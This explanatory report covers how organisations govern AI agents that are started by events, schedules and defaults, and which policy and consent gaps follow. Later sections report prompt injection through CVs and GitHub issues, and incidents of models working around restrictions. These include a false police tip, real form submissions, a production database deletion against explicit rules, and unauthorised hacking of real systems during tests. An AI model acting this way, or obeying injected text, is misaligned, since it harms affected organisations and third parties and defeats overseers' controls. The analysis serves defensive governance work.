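# Governing AI actions that run automatically inside workflows

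## What changes when nobody chooses to use the AI?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Most people encounter these models as chatbots, where they type a question and read the answer. Companies also build models into the software that handles their email, accounts and code, where an incoming message, a schedule or another program can start a model. When nobody chose the run and nobody is watching it, anything the model does is an unattended action. Governing these actions means deciding which are allowed, on whose behalf and within what limits, and then building software that enforces those decisions.

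When an AI runs automatically inside a workflow, people still choose to use it, but they choose earlier and for a whole class of cases. For example, somebody connected the model to a mailbox, or left a setting alone when the vendor changed it. That person never saw the email that set off a particular run.

### An agent that handles invoices

Suppose a company's accounts department receives 200 supplier invoices a day and uses an AI system to process them. The system starts whenever a supplier's email arrives. It reads the invoice, checks the supplier's record, prepares a payment and replies to the supplier. This sequence is a workflow, a series of steps across several pieces of software towards a set business purpose. Over an eight-hour day, a new run begins about every two and a half minutes.

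The company is invented, but Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes a real product similar to its system, in the accounting software Business Central. A background program checks a mailbox for unread email and imports each attached PDF. The agent extracts the details, looks for a matching supplier and drafts a purchase invoice, for up to 500 invoices a day. Employees called agent supervisors review its work. The agent stops sooner than the invented system does, because Microsoft does not let it post documents, the step that enters them finally in the books.

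### From text to effects

A model on its own only produces text. To change anything, it needs tools, which are functions in other software that can, for example, search a mailbox or edit a supplier's record. A tool call is a structured request from the model to run one of these functions, with details such as the supplier, amount, and bank account. Ordinary software then carries out the request.

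A system in which a model chooses and carries out steps this way is called an agent. *AgentArmor* (2025), a paper on defending agents against attack, describes the process as a loop. The model receives standing instructions from the developer and a request from the user. It may write out some reasoning before it produces a tool call. The system runs the tool and adds the output to the model's input. The loop repeats until the task is done.

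In the invoice example, the call that looks up the supplier does not change the company's records. The calls that prepare the payment and send the reply have side effects, meaning they change something outside the model. An enforcement point is a place in the system where other software can refuse the model's request before it takes effect. GitHub, the code-hosting company, builds one into Agentic Workflows, its service for running AI agents on software projects. According to GitHub, the agent only proposes a change, such as a new comment, and a separate job with its own permissions checks the proposal and applies it.

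The loop is vulnerable to prompt injection, which matters a great deal once outsiders can start it. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's PDF all reach the model as text, so the model may take a sentence in the PDF as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may comply.

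Older software had a similar fault. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and badly written sites ran them. Programmers can prevent this attack completely, because a database engine handles commands and data differently and a properly built query keeps them apart. A language model has no such division; it predicts the next fragment from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. For the invoice agent, the dangerous text might be a line of tiny print in an email, asking for payment to a new bank account. Whoever sends that email also decides when the agent runs, and no employee is watching a chat window to notice an odd reply.

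### Fixed steps and chosen steps

Software that reacts to events is much older than AI agents. A mail rule that files every message from one address in one folder also runs with nobody watching. Unlike with an AI agent, a person wrote each step of the rule beforehand, and anyone who reads it can tell what it will do.

In 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguished systems that run models and tools along predefined code paths from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic calls the predefined kind "workflows", but in ordinary business use, a workflow can include steps carried out by an agent. GitHub's documentation similarly contrasts fixed if-then rules with agents that follow plain-language instructions. Its sample file contains instructions for a daily project report covering recent changes, open questions and recommended next steps,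 and the agent has to work out what to look at.

The agent in Microsoft's invoice product moves through the accounting program's screens much as an employee would. Microsoft states that the steps "aren't hardcoded", and the agent uses captions and tooltips to choose the next one. If the program rejects an entry, the agent can process the error message and try a different entry.

Two routes to the same goal can have different effects, which is a problem for anyone who must authorise the work. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records on the company's own machines or send them to another firm's hosted service. The user specified the report and probably never thought about the route. Similarly, where a fixed script would stop if it found no match for a supplier, an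 agent with the necessary tools might search old correspondence or write to the supplier for more information.

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's kit for building agents, an agent can select only from actions its author has already defined, according to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*. A person therefore decides in advance which actions are available, and the model chooses among them during the run.

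### Five ways a run can start

How freely an agent proceeds is separate from what starts it. A model can start in five ways. Ordinarily a person asks, but any of four triggers can also start it without a person asking: an event, a schedule, a default setting or a call from other software.

| How the run starts | Who chose what, and when | What sets off this particular run |
|---|---|---|
| A person asks | The person chooses this run as it begins | The request |
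| A feature is on by default | The vendor chose the setting; an administrator accepted it, or never looked | Ordinary use of the software, or the vendor's own process |
| An event fires | Someone in the organisation chose the type of event beforehand | An email, a new file, a proposed code change, often from an outsider |
| A schedule fires | Someone chose the timing and the instructions once, for all later runs | The clock |
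| Another agent calls | Someone allowed agents to call each other | A model's choice during a different run |

Defaults are the hardest of these to attribute to anyone. They mostly concern embedded AI features, which are AI functions inside software that an organisation already uses for something else. GitHub announced in *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (July 2026) that new models for its coding assistant Copilot would be on for business customers unless an administrator opted out. Enforcement began on 26 August. Under GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026), models that an administrator has never configured inherit the general setting, but open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and models that require data retention are off by default.

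GitHub then extended the approach from models to features. It gave administrators 28 days' notice that any eligible feature they had not configured would turn on on 22 October, as Digital Matters reported in *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026). Explicit earlier decisions still apply, and preview features still need someone to opt in. An administrator who was away would end up with the same settings as one who considered the change and agreed to it.

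GitHub's switches make things available to users without running them, but other defaults start activity outright. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) built prototypes that mirror common AI products. In one, a user asks an agent to book a weekend trip, and the platform also turns on fare tracking and signs the user up for a newsletter, neither of which the user requested.

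With an event trigger, somebody has deliberately chosen the type of event that starts the AI, but not each individual run. In Copilot Studio, the trigger detects an event, such as a new file in a certain folder, and sends the agent a message describing it, called the payload. The agent then selects an action. Microsoft warns that once the author publishes the agent, it reacts every time the event occurs. Other software can also report events. Anthropic gives the example of a monitoring tool that calls Claude when errors pass a threshold. Claude then investigates and drafts a fix before the on-call engineer has opened a terminal.

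In some designs, people don't even fix in advance which events trigger the AI. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) compares ways for software to judge, event by event, whether an agent should step in. The simplest is a table of how often each kind of event required action in past data. Another asks a language model a yes-or-no question at every event and divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A person who turns on such an agent has agreed to let it monitor events, and the software's estimate then determines when it steps in.

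A schedule can start an AI task without anyone choosing to run it each time. Anthropic lets customers save a prompt, a set of code repositories and a set of connectors (links to services such as Slack) as a task that runs hourly, nightly or weekly on Anthropic's servers, even when the customer's laptop is shut. One suggested task reads the day's new bug reports each weeknight, labels them, assigns each to a colleague and posts a summary. A single task can also combine triggers, running every night and again for each proposed code change. According to GitHub's *Triggers*, a workflow author can write just "daily", and GitHub's software picks the time so that jobs do not all start at once.

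When one agent calls another, the last human choice may be several steps back. GitHub lets one agentic workflow start another, with a default limit of one per run. Kochar and colleagues describe a longer chain in which a user asks an agent to arrange a trip. The agent checks the user's calendar and delegates the booking to a travel company's agent, which passes the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent. The user typically knows only the first agent.

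### Presence, activation and action

"We turned the AI on" can describe three separate decisions: including the AI in the software, letting it run unprompted, and permitting it to do a particular thing. Kochar and colleagues give these decisions precise names in a classification that draws on privacy law and an audit of 30 AI products.

Integration concerns whether an AI agent is present in a user's environment at all. The proposed rule is that nobody should add one without the user's real consent, which excludes slipping it in with a software update. Activation concerns whether an agent that is present may run in the background, since a user may reasonably want an assistant available but not running all day. Initiation concerns whether an agent that stays on after finishing a task may begin something new, such as a scheduled job or a reminder, without a request. Autonomy concerns which particular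 actions the agent may take alone. The user can sort tasks into tiers by the sensitivity of the data, the size of the consequences and whether anyone can undo them. The agent handles some tiers alone and must ask about the rest.

In the invoice example, the company accepts integration when it adopts accounting software that includes the agent. It decides on activation and initiation when a finance manager connects the agent to the mailbox. Neither decision settles whether the agent may prepare a £40,000 payment to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. Microsoft's real product also separates presence from activation, since the agent comes with Business Central but does nothing until someone with the right permission configures and activates it.

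Anthropic's rules for scheduled tasks distinguish starting a task from approving its actions. When a trigger fires, Claude receives the saved prompt as its assignment, but Anthropic specifies that the prompt is not live input from the user and cannot count as approval for actions during the run. (An approval is an explicit yes to one action or plan, from a person or an automated reviewer.) The product's default settings make this distinction less clear, because a new task includes all of the customer's connectors unless the customer removes them, and Claude can use them to write as well as read. Someone who meant only to schedule a nightly summary may have enabled Claude to take many other actions.

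Consent can also become outdated. In another prototype by Kochar and colleagues, a user joins a service that helps with office work and consents to it opening files and searching the web. Six months later, the platform adds a tool that sends email and another that tracks the user's behaviour in the background. Without a further check, both tools work immediately, as though the original agreement had covered them. The travel-booking prototype has the same flaw at the level of single actions. If the platform's defaults count as consent, four of the agent's six actions go ahead without the user's approval.

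Kochar and colleagues write about an individual looking after their own privacy. In an organisation, the "user" is several people, who may disagree. In August 2026, for example, Google opened its Gemini chatbot in Classroom, its software for running lessons, to students of all ages. It switched the chatbot on by default wherever a school had already enabled Gemini, applying the school's earlier approval to a new function for its students. After criticism, Google said it would turn its AI tools off for schoolchildren until administrators turned them on, as Prothom Alo reported in *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default*. But a school that refuses the AI also loses Google Search, because Google will not supply the search engine to students without it.

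Even when a person chooses to use the AI, they may not choose which data it uses or where that data goes. In one prototype from Kochar and colleagues, a patient asks an assistant what a blood pressure reading means and whether to adjust a medication. The assistant retrieves the patient's medical records to answer. Unless the patient has objected, the conversation also goes to an analytics log, a dataset for training models and a drug-advertising platform. The patient chose to use the AI and was there to read the answer, but did not pick the records and had no reason to think of the advertiser. An accounts clerk who asks the invoice agent whether a supplier has been paid is in the same position, since the agent may search the mailbox, the payment history and the contract to find out.

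## Why do policies written for users miss these actions?

Most organisations write their AI rules for a person who opens a tool, asks a question and reads the answer. The rules attach duties to those steps, such as checking that the company allows the tool or keeping customer data out of the question. When an email or a software update starts the model instead, those steps may never happen, so the policy may have no effect even though nobody has broken it.

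### Staff rules and tool lists

An acceptable-use policy sets out what staff may do with AI. Morgan Lewis' *AI Usage Policies Revisited*, a law firm's guide, lists a common clause that forbids staff to use customer data with generative AI unless the customer has consented in writing. The clause depends on an employee deciding to put data into a tool. Suppose a company connects an agent to its complaints mailbox. Every message contains customer data, but no customer has consented and no employee has pasted the data into a tool. The person who connected the mailbox arguably broke the rule for every customer who later writes in, but they were configuring software and probably didn't think of it as using customer data with AI.

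According to Morgan Lewis, many policies require human verification of AI output and make users responsible for all content they produce with AI. An agent that answers complaints by itself sends its reply before anyone can verify it, and it is unclear who the "user" is.

Some companies supplement their policies with a catalogue of approved tools and the permitted uses of each. Employees have a reason to consult it when they pick a tool, but not when a tool they already use is updated. Accounting software approved years ago for bookkeeping stays on the list under the same name after the vendor adds an agent. Similarly, an entry reading "GitHub Copilot" would have stayed accurate when GitHub turned on Copilot features that administrators had never configured. Companies can add new tools to their catalogues as they emerge, but this misses new functions in tools already listed. A tool's name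 also doesn't show what starts a run, and the same approved assistant may wait for questions in one department and react to every incoming email in another.

### Disclosing what nobody noticed

A duty to disclose AI use assumes that people know when they have used it. Zach Justus and Nik Janos of California State University, Chico, questioned that assumption in Inside Higher Ed when Apple was first building AI into the iPhone. They cite a University of Pennsylvania guideline that tells students to cite AI contributions like any other reference material. A student can do that after a session with ChatGPT, but it is much harder after a web search that put an AI summary above the results, or after typing an essay in a word processor that finishes sentences. Justus and Janos ask whether a student who uses the assistant in a PDF reader to find a half-remembered point has broken a class ban on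 AI. They concede that the suggested policies they helped draft for their own university had the same flaw.

They propose replacing syllabus rules with a continuing conversation between teachers and students. That may work in a classroom, but when a workflow runs unattended, no user is present to talk to.

Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* requires some disclosures to come from the software itself. Agents that deal with outsiders must identify themselves as AI at the start of every interaction, and internal agents that send emails or post messages must mark them as coming from AI. This works even if no employee knows that the agent ran. However, it covers only messages, so it misses an agent that changes a supplier's record or fails to forward a complaint.

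### What notice and consent assume

Kochar and colleagues explain that privacy rules in the United States mostly rely on notice and choice. An organisation publishes its data practices, and users agree, object or keep using the service. Continued use is weak evidence of a choice even when a person is using the service directly. When incoming emails trigger an AI action, every email from a stranger counts as continued use, even if the account holder hasn't thought about the service since signing up.

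Policies written for users had problems before agents existed. People deal with too many companies to evaluate each one's data practices, and some harms appear only after companies combine data over time. Agents make these problems worse because they can pass data to companies the user has never heard of.

An administrator who would rather object needs a setting to change. Kochar and colleagues looked for such settings in October 2026. They began with 22 companies: the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI companies and two more chatbot makers. Four had no suitable product, which left 30 products from 18 companies. They used a language model to find privacy policies, help pages and developer documents, then checked every page themselves. They recorded 788 settings and actions that let someone stop or limit a data practice or an AI behaviour.

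| Control | Products that document at least one |
|---|---|
| Turn an AI feature or assistant on or off | 18 of 22 |
| Limit which apps, sites, files and networks an agent can reach | 21 of 28 |
| Pause or delete scheduled and background tasks | 14 of 25 |
| Stop proactive suggestions and background AI | 8 of 24 |

The totals differ because some controls don't apply to every product. A standalone chatbot, for instance, has no separate AI feature to turn off. Most of the products let customers remove at least one AI feature, but only a third have a documented way to keep the AI and stop it from acting unprompted. The sample is small, so that third is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 53%. A product counts as having a type of control if it has just one, so the 18 products with an off switch may contain other AI features without one.

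Only 40% of the settings and actions had a documented default, and the share was 19% for opt-outs that a customer has to request from the company. An administrator who has never changed a setting often can't tell from the public documentation whether the feature is already running, which makes it hard to know if there is anything to object to.

Kochar and colleagues audited what companies document and did not test whether the controls work. They may also have missed settings behind a login or in enterprise contracts, so a large business customer may know more about its defaults than these figures suggest.

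### A consent record that survives updates

Kochar and colleagues also built a remedy for the outdated consent in their office-assistant prototype, where the user accepts file access and web search and an update later adds an email tool and a behaviour tracker. At sign-up, the system stores a versioned record of the tool categories the user accepted, and it checks every later tool call against that record. The user has not accepted the categories the new tools belong to, communication and analytics, so both tools stay off unless the user approves them. The check applies even to the tracker, which is started by the platform, not the user.

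This improves on a consent screen because the system checks at each call whether an earlier decision covers the new action, and nobody needs to be present for the check to work. It also reverses the default, so new tools stay off if nobody reviews the update that adds them.

However, the protection can't distinguish between tools in the same category. If an update replaced the web search tool with one that sends queries to a different company, the new tool would presumably still count as web search and pass. Frequent updates would also produce frequent questions. Kochar and colleagues warn against repeating the web's flood of cookie banners and leave it to future user studies to find out how many questions people can handle.

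The user also has to trust whoever runs the check. Kochar and colleagues compare an agent on the user's own machine, where the user can inspect what it kept, with one that completes a purchase overnight on a company's servers. Even if the settings are identical, the user cannot confirm that the company honoured them.

Another prototype shows the same problem with a standing preference, which a user sets once and software then attaches to every request. An agent researches a phone across eight publishers and passes each one the user's preference that the query not be logged. The publishers that honour the preference stop logging, but the AI provider's own log hardly changes. The web's Do Not Track signal failed because it relied on companies regulating themselves. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, has the force of law in California, and compliance is slowly improving.

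### Three institutions and the AI they didn't ask for

Stanford University's framework covers AI features that vendors add to licensed tools after the university bought them, provided the system touches administrative data or other data in the university's high-risk class. An old approval therefore doesn't exempt a new feature. Changes that send a running system back for review include access to new data, a new tool or permission to write, a wider audience and a different underlying model. The framework doesn't cover ordinary automation with no machine learning.

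The framework, which the university says is neither a policy nor a mandate, depends heavily on the "deployer", the person who puts a system into use. The deployer confirms that the system is in scope, classifies it and completes a checklist. When an update adds a feature that is already switched on, there may be no deployer in the ordinary sense, so someone on the staff has to notice the feature and take on the role.

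The US government split the question between two memoranda to federal agencies, both signed in April 2025 by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget. A White House list running to June 2026 shows no replacement for either. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the memorandum on buying AI (M-25-22), exempts much of the AI that arrives through software updates. It excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor or map navigation system. To decide whether a product is exempt, agencies should consider whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes besides AI. Word processing software that suggests text would likely be exempt, but software that people buy mainly for its AI would not.

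*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21; Vought, 2025) repeats that definition of an "AI system", including its exclusion, but applies its requirements to any functionality that implements or relies on AI, rather than to the whole system around it. The most natural reading is that an agency can buy a word processor without following M-25-22 but must still follow M-25-21 when it uses the AI inside. If a summarising feature became a principal basis for deciding benefit claims, the agency would have to test it and assess its impact. M-25-21 also recognises risks from actions that nobody notices, for example when an application performs a background task or silently declines to act.

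The exemption matters most for warnings about updates. M-25-22 tells agencies to consider contract terms that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. But because the memo exempts common commercial products, this instruction doesn't cover office software, where new AI features are most likely to appear without the agency requesting them. An agency could still negotiate such terms. Vought also tells agencies to decide when a contract should require contractors to disclose their use of AI, since they may use it when the government doesn't expect it.

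The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) reports that the Parliament disabled built-in AI features on the work devices of members and staff in February 2026. Politico's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears* quotes the internal email, in which the support desk said that some features sent data off the device for tasks the device could do itself, and that it was still assessing how much data reached the providers. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* describes the measure as temporary. The Parliament would not specify which features it had disabled, and the public accounts appear to rest on that one email, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the measure was.

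Once the features are off, someone has to choose to turn them back on before they run again. The Parliament didn't need to prove harm first, only that it could not yet tell where the data went. But staff lose harmless features along with risky ones. The method also works only if the features can be turned off, and someone has to check again after each update. It doesn't affect other people's software, so a lobbyist's AI assistant can still read and summarise whatever a member sends to the lobbyist.

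### What rules for people still do

User policies are still useful because a person has to connect the mailbox, and a policy can restrict who may do so. For example, a company could allow only its finance director to connect an agent to any mailbox that receives bank details. That rule applies during configuration, when a person is always involved, and it limits every run that follows. The usual ban on using personal AI accounts for company business, which Morgan Lewis also lists, covers an employee who builds a private automation at home and connects it to the office inbox.

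Policies also assign responsibility for the result. Stanford University requires every agent to have a human or team owner. The owner of a personal agent is the person who deployed it, and the owner of a departmental agent is the service or business owner. Logs must link each action to the agent's identity, the accountable person, and the versions of the model and prompt. In M-25-21, Vought requires a named individual to sign to accept the risk of each high-impact use. A use is high-impact when AI serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights, safety or access to services. These duties work for unattended actions because they fall on the people who set up and own the system.

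But naming an owner on a form may not be enough. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a three-day workshop where 30 experts discussed the problem, argues that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand what is happening, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. The owner of the invoice agent might see only the finished payment, even though the mistake happened several tool calls earlier and another company holds the log. A single workflow can combine a model, plug-ins and other agents from different suppliers, but existing duties mostly fall on particular roles, such as the provider or deployer of a system.

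Jenkins and colleagues also ask when a one-off approval has to become continuous checking, and who may withdraw the approval after an agent gains a new tool, but they leave these questions to future research. Their conclusions are expert judgement, and they did not measure how often named owners fail. Still, the questions apply to every policy in this section that relies on a decision made at the start.

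### Sorting by risk instead of by name

An obvious fix is to base rules on the consequences of a use instead of a list of tools. A rule about hiring decisions applies equally to a standalone chatbot and to a feature that suddenly appeared in the personnel software. This approach also exempts trivial uses, which makes people more likely to take reviews of consequential ones seriously. Both Stanford's framework and M-25-21 work this way.

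Stanford classifies agents by both risk tier and role. An agent may serve one person, run an internal workflow or deal with outsiders, and its duties increase in that order. When agents call each other, the highest category in the chain applies to all of them. The invoice agent would count as an internal workflow agent while it only drafted payments, and probably as external-facing once it replied to suppliers. But whatever the agent's role, if the risk is below high, the deployer of an approved product certifies it and can use it immediately, without anyone else's review. A mistaken classification could therefore go unnoticed until something went wrong, although Stanford can discipline people who certify inaccurately.

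Federal hiring is a practical test of tiers. Under M-25-21, AI is presumed to be high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions such as pre-employment screening, pay or promotion. An official who decides that one of these uses isn't high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, complained that agencies had been "overly cautious" in tending to treat any AI in hiring as high-impact, according to Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026). OPM accepts that AI used for final hiring decisions and promotions is usually high-impact. It says AI that supports the evaluation of applicants likely is not, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

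OPM has a point about over-classification. One of its planned tools puts job descriptions into plain language, and a full impact assessment for that would waste time. Gabe Menchaca, a former budget official now at the Niskanen Center, a think tank, told Federal News Network that agencies are so risk-averse that they often wait for OPM's permission even where they could experiment.

Still, "principal basis" is hard to apply in practice. Suppose an agent ranks 400 applications overnight and a recruiter reads the top 30. The recruiter chooses among those 30, but the ranking in effect rejected the other 370 applicants, whose names the recruiter never saw. OPM wants human review to remain central, but that depends on how far down the list the recruiter reads that morning, which the official who assigned the tier months earlier could not have known.

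Tiers also go out of date. M-25-21 calls for reassessment after a significant modification, and Stanford requires reclassification after a change of model or tools. Both depend on someone learning of the change, so vendors need to announce updates, and new features should preferably stay off by default until someone has looked at them.

A tier applies to a use in general, even when it is correct and current. The invoice agent has the same tier when it prepares a £40 payment to a regular supplier as when it prepares a £40,000 payment to an account that changed yesterday. To treat those payments differently, a rule has to be applied to each payment when the agent proposes it.

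## How do automatically triggered systems go wrong?

Most documented failures have one of four causes: an agent misjudges what its task requires, has access the task does not need, acts on a real system that its operators believed it could not reach, or is steered by text from someone outside the organisation. These causes overlap. The best-documented cases come mostly from AI companies' own tests or from software development, because businesses seldom publish failures in routine work such as invoice processing. In each incident below, nobody chose the harmful action, and the controls that should have prevented it did not take effect.

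### Misjudging the task

Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed the case in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

An automated test started a run in which Claude had to invent example tasks for web pages the test picked at random, then carry them out. One page concerned a homicide and had a form for tips. Search Engine Journal reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Judging from the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, which would mean it treated a live police form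 as an exercise.

The control was a written list of things Claude was not to do: log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, which quotes Anthropic. The list did not prohibit submitting forms. Most people would probably call a false murder tip destructive, but Claude had to make that judgement itself, and nothing between it and the website stopped the submission.

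The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Officials did not explain why the website filtered it, and that may have been luck. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police, who had not known about the tip, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic ended the test and added a validation step for future tests.

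Stricter instructions can fail too. In another test Anthropic describes, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. In a third test, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real government website and submitted the real form. This happened several times in the same evaluation, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

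Anthropic describes most of the behaviour it reported as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The invoice agent would show the same fault if it made up a plausible order number because a payment form required one and the invoice had none. *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* (Asianet Newsable) reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for getting round tool restrictions, which suggests that training had encouraged some of this behaviour.

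### More access than the task needs

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave a first-hand account about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a login credential that didn't match.

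The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed a token to do this, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation on the account. The volume held the live data, and a single request, which took nine seconds, removed the database and apparently its backups too. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

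A person had given the agent its job, so the run was not strictly an automatically triggered one. But nobody had asked for a deletion or could have stepped in within nine seconds. A nightly job with access to the same file could have done the same damage.

One of the two controls was a set of written rules, in both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project settings, against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked for an explanation will write a plausible one whether or not it matches what happened. It is clear, though, that the rules were in place and did not prevent the deletion.

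The other control was a delay that let customers undo deletions. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the company's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their systems, held every deletion for 48 hours. Railway had built this safeguard for people using the dashboard, but the agent used the API, the interface through which other programs send requests, where deletions took effect immediately.

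Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but the set-up process didn't make it obvious which one to choose. In both versions, the agent could read a file containing a token with authority over the whole account.

The damage was also smaller than Crane first feared. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Railway recovered the data and that Crane confirmed this. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours.

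*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) lists several other cases like PocketOS, including an agent that deleted a researcher's emails despite explicit instructions not to. It concludes that instructions in ordinary language are not enforceable limits, since a model can ignore them, misread them or lose track of them during a long session.

### Real systems behind a test

AI companies measure how well their models can hack by having them attack mock targets in a closed environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four evaluation runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations that nobody had chosen as targets. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment online. All four runs used evaluations from the same outside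 partner, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

The main control was meant to be isolation from the internet, but the isolation that everyone assumed was in place didn't exist. Telling Claude that it was in a simulation added to the problem, because an attack on a real company then looked like part of the exercise. Anthropic had also switched off the monitoring and classifiers (separate programs that sort a model's requests into safe and unsafe) that normally guard against misuse, as is standard in tests of hacking ability. That left only the model's own safety training. According to Mint, one unreleased model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, although Anthropic still counts that run among the four.

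Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the first search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. The search missed transcripts from a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these transcripts in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

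It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. So the January break-in had gone unnoticed for more than six months at a company that keeps detailed transcripts of what its models do. An ordinary business with partial logs would probably be worse at detecting such incidents.

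Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors test runs in real time. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, if a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October findings, Anthropic also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards were reliable. According to Asianet Newsable, the new blocking tools stopped every reported case when Anthropic tested them, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is only weak evidence that the tools would stop new ones.

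The same mistake is easy to make outside a laboratory. A company might test its invoice agent on a copy of the accounting system without noticing that the copy is still connected to the bank.

### Text from strangers

OpenAI's public GitHub project for Codex, its coding agent, had a workflow that labeled new "issues", the bug reports and requests that outsiders post. Whenever somebody opened an issue, the workflow pasted its title and text into a prompt and asked Codex to choose labels. A second job then applied them. A stranger could therefore trigger the workflow and write part of the model's prompt.

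The control was a setting that restricts which users can start the agent, and the workflow's author had set it to allow everyone, which is understandable in a tool meant for reports from the public. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the workflow as its main example of a wider weakness, and OpenAI's maintainers acknowledged the researchers' report. The paper doesn't describe a real attack on the workflow, and a few wrong labels would do little harm.

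Wang and colleagues cite a more harmful incident, known as Clinejection, in which text in an issue steered an agent. Combined with a second weakness, this compromised another project's release process and made it possible to publish an unauthorised software package.

The Codex workflow contains both of the patterns that Wang and colleagues define:

- In prompt-to-agent injection, outside text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools, and the agent may use those tools as the stranger wishes.
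- In prompt-to-script injection, outside text influences the model's answer, and an ordinary script later acts on that answer. The model needs no tools at all.

Some systems, such as GitHub's Agentic Workflows, separate the agent from the job that applies its changes. Because of prompt-to-script injection, this separation protects a project only if the second job checks what it receives.

### A scan of 13,392 workflows

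Wang and colleagues investigated how many real projects have this weakness. They studied GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a software project when something happens there. Developers build these jobs partly from reusable components, which GitHub calls "actions".

The researchers first collected 1,033 components described as AI-assisted, from GitHub's marketplace and from keyword searches. They used a language model to record what each one accepts, produces and restricts, then checked 100 of the records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. Of the 1,033 components, 301 did not use a language model, 572 used one without giving it tools to act with, and 160 ran a true agent. Only 21 of the 1,033 had an explicit control over who could start them.

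The researchers next looked for workflows that use these components. They wrote a program that marks any text an outsider could have written, such as an issue's title, as "tainted" and follows it through the workflow file. If tainted text goes into a model's prompt, the program treats the model's answer as tainted too. It reports a problem when tainted text reaches an agent with tools, or when a tainted answer reaches a script that can change something. It then discards any case where an effective guard, such as a check that the user has permission to edit the project, would keep an outsider from starting the run.

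| Result | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Workflows scanned, from 10,792 projects | 13,392 |
| Outside text has a path to an agent or script | 881 |
| An effective guard blocks the path | 362 |
| The program reports a vulnerability | 519 |
| The researchers confirm it by hand | 496 |
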